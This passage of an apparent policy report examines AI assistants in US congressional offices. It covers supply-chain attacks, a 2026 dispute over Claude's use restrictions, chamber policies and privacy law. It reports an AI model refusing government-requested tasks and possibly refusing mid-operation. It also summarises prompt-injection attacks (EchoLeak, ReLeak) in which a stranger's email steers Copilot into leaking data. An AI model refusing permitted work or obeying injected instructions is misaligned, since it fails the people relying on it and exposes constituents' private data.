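A digital signature on a component shows who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. It would not have helped with Amazon Q, because Amazon's own build system produced the bad release. LiteLLM's attackers bypassed the official release process and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. PyPI supports signed records that let users check whether a release came through the usual process, so a customer who required one could have rejected those versions.

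### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists everything a product contains. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, an agency with one for each of its AI tools could have found out within minutes which tools included the library, even indirectly.

Under 2021 guidance from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, these lists should at least give each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and relationship to other components, along with the list's author and date. In August 2025 CISA proposed adding each component's fingerprint and licence, the tool that produced the list, and the stage of development at which it did so. After the Commission breach, CERT-EU advised organisations to keep an inventory of the tools they use to build and test software, verify signatures on updates and subscribe to security notices for critical components.

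CERT-EU's inventory covers tools that developers run on their code but don't ship, which an ordinary bill of materials can miss. LiteLLM, for example, scanned its code with Trivy but didn't include Trivy in the library, so a list of the library's contents could be complete without mentioning it.

The list also can't show that a component is malicious. LiteLLM's bad version 1.82.7 would have looked like any other entry until someone reported it. For a rented assistant, the list may go out of date whenever the supplier changes its servers. It normally leaves out the wording of tool descriptions and the tokens that suppliers hold, and it can't show a backdoor in a model's parameters. An office could keep its own record of tokens, listing what each one opens, who stores it and when it expires. Drift's customers would have needed such a record in August 2025 to know which tokens to cancel.

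### The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk"

In 2026 the US government called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about how the military could use Claude. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and in April an appeals court refused to suspend it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department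 of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The government's reasons appear in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas. The Department said this left it unsure that Claude would work when needed.

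Anthropic replied that it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its limits on military use were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not directly see how the Department used the model. It also offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The government's briefs repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and the California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

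The courts have reached opposite results under two statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled one designation unlawful. It found that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which the court attributed largely to the company's public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

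On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

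The legal question is largely what counts as tampering. The statute in the D.C. case covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on its use. The LiteLLM attack easily fits that description. The majority applied the statute to Anthropic because they thought the Department reasonably feared that the company might alter Claude's design to block tasks the Department considered authorised. In its petition, Anthropic objects that this reading requires no "evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), though its members have an obvious interest in a narrow definition.

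The broad phrase "or otherwise manipulate" somewhat supports the majority's reading. But "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest a hidden, hostile act, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Neither court found that the company had secretly altered a model.

Dependence on a supplier is the more persuasive part of the government's case. A military unit that relies on Claude could be in trouble if it refused a task mid-operation, whatever Anthropic's motives. But any closed model could fail this way, and the usual answer is a second supplier. The government could reply that the danger was greater with Anthropic because it had rejected the Department's terms. The California court thought it telling that Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if he feared sabotage. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because a government can want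 a product and still distrust the company that controls it.

In this case, "supply-chain risk" mainly refers to a disagreement over terms of use, which the Department treated as a sign that the supplier might later tamper with its product. Even the D.C. Circuit's majority said the exclusion was based on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. A legislator's office cannot tell from the label whether Claude is more likely than another assistant to leak a constituent's letter, and Claude was still on the House's approved list in June, three months after the designation.

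## Whether office rules and contracts protect constituents

An approved list determines which assistants staff may use, but not what they may type into them or which files the assistants may search. To manage those risks, legislatures and agencies keep constituent information out of the assistant, keep the assistant away from mail and files, or allow both and trust the vendor's contract and a government-grade cloud.

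### Three strategies

The House's main rule is to keep constituent information out of AI assistants. An assistant that never receives this information can't leak it under any attack. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* describes the House policy of September 2024, citing a review by the POPVOX Foundation. Staff may generally use AI for internal work without sensitive information. They need a manager's approval to generate letters to constituents, and they may not use a constituent's personal information in casework. According to The Washington Post, staff may have a chatbot draft the reply but can't tell it who the constituent is.

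The Senate limits its Copilot Chat to what a user shares with it. The memo that 404 Media published doesn't ban connected tools, but by late September the Senate had authorised only chatbots, which has much the same effect. Supporters of this restriction can say that a person, not a search program, decides what the model reads.

The Department of the Interior (2026) relies on contracts and cloud services to protect data. Its policy lets staff use sensitive data, including personal details, only with tools "within approved trust boundaries". They may use other AI tools over public networks if they keep sensitive data out. The best argument for this strategy is that many agencies already trust Microsoft or Google with their email. If the assistant runs inside the same protected service, constituents' letters don't go to anyone new.

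Congress uses both office rules and contracts. The House bars staff from entering constituent information into chatbots but bought a version of Copilot that can search staff email. The Senate approved three chatbots for official data and assured staff that data in Copilot Chat has the same protection as other Senate data, yet in its policy it also advises staff not to enter personally identifiable information.

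### From ban to purchase

In June 2023 the House banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed limited use of the paid one. In March 2024 it banned Copilot. The guidance from Catherine Szpindor, then the Chief Administrative Officer, cited "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to Axios' *Scoop*. Her office said it would remove Copilot from House Windows computers and block it.

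The ban covered the commercial version of Copilot, and the office promised to evaluate a government version when Microsoft released one. TechRadar's *US Congress bans staff from using Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft was then offering government customers Copilot Studio, a related tool for building custom assistants. Microsoft said it stored these customers' content in the United States, physically separate from other customers' content, and let only certain screened employees open it.

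The House-wide policy followed that September. The Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) described it as a foundation to build on, with a process for staff to propose new tools. Meanwhile, an AI working group tried ChatGPT with dozens of House offices, according to FedScoop. Axios reported that the House promised "heightened legal and data protections" when it announced the Copilot pilot in September 2025. Officials also saw Copilot as a safer way to keep work inside one system, since the House already used Microsoft software.

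The House objected in 2024 to where its data was going, and a government contract can change that, so the reversal is less contradictory than it looks. But public accounts of the purchase cover contracts, prices and data protection, not whether a stranger's email could manipulate the assistant. EchoLeak, an attack of this kind, had been public for three months by then. The House's technical staff may well have tested for such attacks without announcing it.

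### Whether staff know and follow the House rule

The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff for its August 2026 report, and most of the staff said they didn't know the rules. A former senior Republican House staffer described a "free-for-all" in an office that subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude. The aide who keeps a database of reporters in a personal Claude account knew that constituent data was off limits but was unsure about the rest.

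In theory, someone who breaks the House rules can lose access to AI tools, lose their job, or face a fine or prison. Nobody the newspaper asked could name anyone either chamber had formally disciplined. People familiar with House operations knew of no enforcement by the Chief Administrative Officer, whose spokesperson would not comment on potential cases.

The House relies largely on staff to report their colleagues or themselves, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that staff rarely paste constituents' letters into chatbots. The staff interviewed were not a random sample, and someone who can't recite the policy may still keep medical records out of a chatbot. None of the staff quoted admitted to entering constituent information.

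Senator Elissa Slotkin's office requires staff to take AI training, bars them from uploading constituents' personal information, and makes unannounced spot checks. These checks could catch careless use of an office account but would probably miss use of a personal account on an aide's own phone.

Neither chamber publishes its policy. In FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation argues that this makes accountability difficult. A constituent who wants to know whether an office may put her letter into a chatbot has to rely on press reports or ask the office.

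### Whether casework can be kept separate

The House can keep some constituent information separate because much of it is in dedicated casework software. Ken Ward, who leads the House Digital Service, said at a December 2025 hearing that each member's data is in one of a few proprietary systems and that other vendors can't access it (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026).

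The House rule, as The Washington Post describes it, is against putting constituent information into a chatbot. But constituents send email, and the connected Copilot searches email. A caseworker who asks Copilot for this week's deadlines may get a veteran's appeal date without having typed anything about a veteran. The House wrote its policy a year before it announced the purchase of a tool that fetches material by itself, which may explain the gap. An office could close the gap by excluding caseworkers' mailboxes from Copilot or by not giving caseworkers a licence.

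Casework also involves people other than the caseworker. Representative Norma Torres told the hearing that some of her office's cases had been open for ten years. She wanted anyone who answered the phone, often an intern, to be able to give a constituent an update without seeing a Social Security number. Ward proposed a House-controlled data store for each member, with different permissions for different parts of the data. He said the House was not proposing to put all of that data into a language model.

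Even so, the House's technical staff want more software to use this data. Ward (2025) argues in written testimony that the House "should securely expand access to constituent data", and he told the hearing that the data in an office's casework system could have its own chatbot. If the House builds one, it will need to make an exception to its rule, which excludes this data.

### A letter without its name

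Suppose Maria Keller's letter about her disability claim says this:

> I'm 58 and drove the school bus in Millbrook until my multiple sclerosis got too bad. My brother died in the sawmill fire in 2019 and I've been raising his boys. Social Security has postponed my hearing twice, and I'll lose the house in June.

A caseworker deletes her name, address and claim number before pasting it into a chatbot. Say that Millbrook is a town of 6,000 people, half of them women, that one woman in 80 is 58, and that one in 100 of those has driven a school bus. (The town and all these rates are invented.) The expected number of other people who fit is

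$$6{,}000\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{80}\times\tfrac{1}{100}=0.375$$

and the chance that nobody else fits is about $e^{-0.375}$, or 69%. If one woman in 200 has multiple sclerosis, the expected number falls to about 0.002 and the chance that Keller is the only match rises to 99.8%. The calculation treats the facts as independent, which they aren't quite, but a more careful one would hardly help her.

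Someone could identify her by searching for the fire. The search would bring up her brother's obituary, which names his two sisters, and anyone in Millbrook could say which of them drove the bus. Ordinary details can be just as revealing. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together could single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle's 2006 recalculation put the figure at 63%.

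Some guidance addresses this. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy* bars case details, medical information and immigration status as well as names and addresses. *AI Tools for Casework*, written when the House had approved only the paid version of ChatGPT, advised caseworkers to leave out any "identifiable information". A caseworker following either document could not paste in Keller's letter with only the name removed.

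The caseworker could instead type that a constituent has had a disability hearing postponed twice, is about to lose her home and wants an earlier date. That description fits many people and is enough for a decent draft. Rewriting one letter this way takes a minute. But a caseworker who wants a summary of Keller's 60-page file would have to read all of it to remove the identifying facts, and by then would hardly need the summary. The House rule therefore works for drafting replies but comes close to banning the use of AI to summarize files.

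### Keeping the assistant away from mail

The software enforces the Senate's restriction, so it doesn't depend on staff remembering a rule. The restriction blocks most of the prompt-injection thefts that researchers have demonstrated against Copilot, because attacks such as EchoLeak and ReLeak relied on Copilot fetching a stranger's email by itself.

It also makes the chatbot a good deal less useful. A Senate caseworker can't ask it which constituents are still waiting to hear from the Department of Veterans Affairs. To use it on a real letter, the caseworker has to paste the letter in, and the Senate's policy advises against that if the letter contains personal details.

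Some of the benefit, however, doesn't require access to mail. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told the House hearing that the state's call-centre staff look up answers with an internal tool, and she recommended restricting such tools to a fixed set of documents. She said practices like these had helped cut the time to answer a call from 40 minutes to 3, though she didn't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes. A Senate office could fill a similar tool with agency rules and the senator's published positions, and a stranger couldn't add to that collection by sending an email.

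There is little evidence for the common objection that staff who can't get a useful tool at work will use their own, where the office has no contract, logs or control. Hammond, an expert at the Foundation for American Innovation, told NOTUS that House staff use AI tools daily "regardless of the official policy", but that is an outsider's assertion. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) profiles Zachary Florman, a House communications director who built a tracker of floor business with his own Gemini subscription. He did it in his free time with public information, so it wasn't a breach. But Florman says he can't code, which shows how little skill an aide now needs to build a private tool.

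The clearest examples of unsupervised use in an identified chamber come from the House, even though it offers a connected assistant. About half of its Copilot licences were unused in August. This suggests that the lack of a connected tool is not the main reason staff turn to other accounts. Some prefer another model. Copilot also declines to criticise parties or politicians, which makes it a poor tool for a press secretary.

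Security staff in both chambers could measure this by counting visits from office computers to consumer AI services before and after an office received a connected assistant. If visits fell sharply, the objection would be serious. The count would miss personal phones, so staff would also need an anonymous survey.

The Senate may not keep its restriction for long. Hemingway, the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, told senators in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (2026) that her office planned to review agents in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. She also wants a data scientist to develop a language model that runs on the Senate's own machines. With such a model, the Senate wouldn't have to rely on a vendor's promises about stored prompts. It would get no extra protection from prompt injection, because a hostile letter can steer a model just as easily wherever it runs.

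### What a government contract covers

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's system for approving cloud services. A provider normally has an assessor check its service against security controls from NIST's catalogue, with more than 300 controls at the "moderate" level. Executive agencies generally have to use authorised services for federal data, but Congress can choose whether to.

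FedRAMP is usually one of several assurances that a government customer gets.

| Assurance | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorisation | The cloud service's ordinary security, such as logins, encryption, logging and repairs | Prompt injection, over-shared files, backdoors in the model, and connectors outside the approved service |
| No-training clause | The vendor's use of prompts and files to train its models, and so any later extraction from those models | Theft from the context window, the mailbox or the logs, and memorisation by a model that the office fine-tunes itself |
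| Retention limit | How long the vendor keeps prompts and answers | Anything stolen before deletion, and copies in the office's own files |
| Data location | The country where the vendor stores the data, and sometimes where it processes it | Anyone who can get the assistant to send data out, wherever they are |

These protections are useful. FedRAMP's repair requirements, for example, matter because vendors have to fix flaws like EchoLeak on their own servers. But the assurances in the table mostly govern what the vendor does with the data, while in prompt injection an outsider misuses the access that the office gave its assistant. If the government version of Copilot shared the ReLeak flaws, an attacker could have used them even while Microsoft honoured every assurance.

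Contracts also cover only the approved product. The Department of the Interior's staff must judge whether a document is sensitive, from its markings or by asking, and then choose a permitted tool. If they misjudge it, they can repeat the New South Wales mistake even with an excellent contract in force. The contract also may not cover every feature an office switches on, as with Copilot's web search.

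Against the attacks on Copilot, a more helpful clause would require the vendor, whenever it fixes a flaw that exposed data, to search its records for earlier use of the flaw and report the result to the customer. The House has some bargaining power because it holds 6,000 licences, but a county benefits office has very little and would probably need its state to negotiate on its behalf.

Constituents normally can't enforce any of these clauses, because the contract is between the office and the vendor.

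### What agencies owe by law

Keller's strongest legal rights concern the copy of her file that Social Security holds. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records about citizens and permanent residents that a federal agency retrieves by name or by an identifier such as a Social Security number. The agency must protect the records, let her see and correct them, and get her written consent before disclosing them, unless a listed exception applies. The same duties apply to a contractor that runs such a records system for the agency.

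The Act gives Keller less help after a leak. To win damages, she would have to show that the agency's violation was intentional or wilful and that she suffered "actual damages", which the Supreme Court limited to financial loss in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012). An agency that bought an approved assistant and was attacked with a new kind of prompt injection would probably not have acted wilfully, and Keller's distress at a stranger knowing her diagnosis would not count as actual damages.

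The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for the executive branch, issued two main memos on AI in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, requires agencies to write policies on generative AI and publish inventories of how they use AI. It sets stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it, train the staff who run it, and give people who are harmed a way to appeal. A tool that recommends denying benefit claims would probably count as high-impact, but an assistant that only summarises letters might not, even though it could leak just as much data.

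Under the companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, new contracts must bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. OMB added terms for language models in December 2025, but they cover accuracy and ideological neutrality, not leaks.

Agencies must follow NIST's federal security standards, which direct them to the catalogue of controls that FedRAMP also uses. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and so is its companion profile for generative AI, which does discuss prompt injection. In August 2025 NIST began developing versions of its security controls for AI systems, which could eventually add prompt injection to the routine assessments that agencies already have to carry out.

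### What Congress owes

When Keller signs a privacy release form, Social Security can send her file, including her medical history, to her representative's office. The Privacy Act doesn't cover the file once it is there, because Congress is not an "agency" under the Act. The chamber's internal rules apply instead. OMB's memos don't bind Congress either, and Keller can't use the Freedom of Information Act to ask the office what its AI assistant did with her letter.

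A constituent whose information leaked might try to sue the government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers the legislative branch. She would have to show that state law would hold a private person liable for the same conduct, and the government could argue that choosing an assistant was a policy judgement that the Act exempts. Her practical remedies are to complain to the member or vote for someone else, and both require her to know about the leak.

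Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation, an MP who takes up a constituent's case is normally a data controller, the person legally responsible for the data. The MP needs a contract that limits an AI vendor to processing the data on the MP's instructions. If a leak puts people at risk, the MP must generally report it to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, and must also tell the constituents if the risk to them is high. Constituents can ask for copies of their data, complain to the Commissioner and claim compensation, including for distress.

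British law gives constituents a right to be told about a leak, and gives MPs a reason to ask harder questions before connecting an assistant to the casework inbox. But it doesn't stop an assistant from following a stranger's instructions, and an MP with four staff may not notice a leak. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, an MP acting on a constituent's request can handle health information and other sensitive details without separate explicit consent when the work requires it.

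Members of Congress could reasonably object to an executive-branch regulator inspecting their files, since they often write to agencies on behalf of people in disputes with those agencies. Congress solved a similar problem in employment law with the Congressional Accountability Act of 1995, which applied a dozen or so workplace laws to Congress and set up an independent office within the legislative branch to administer them. Congress could use the same arrangement for constituent information, starting with a duty to tell people when their details have leaked.
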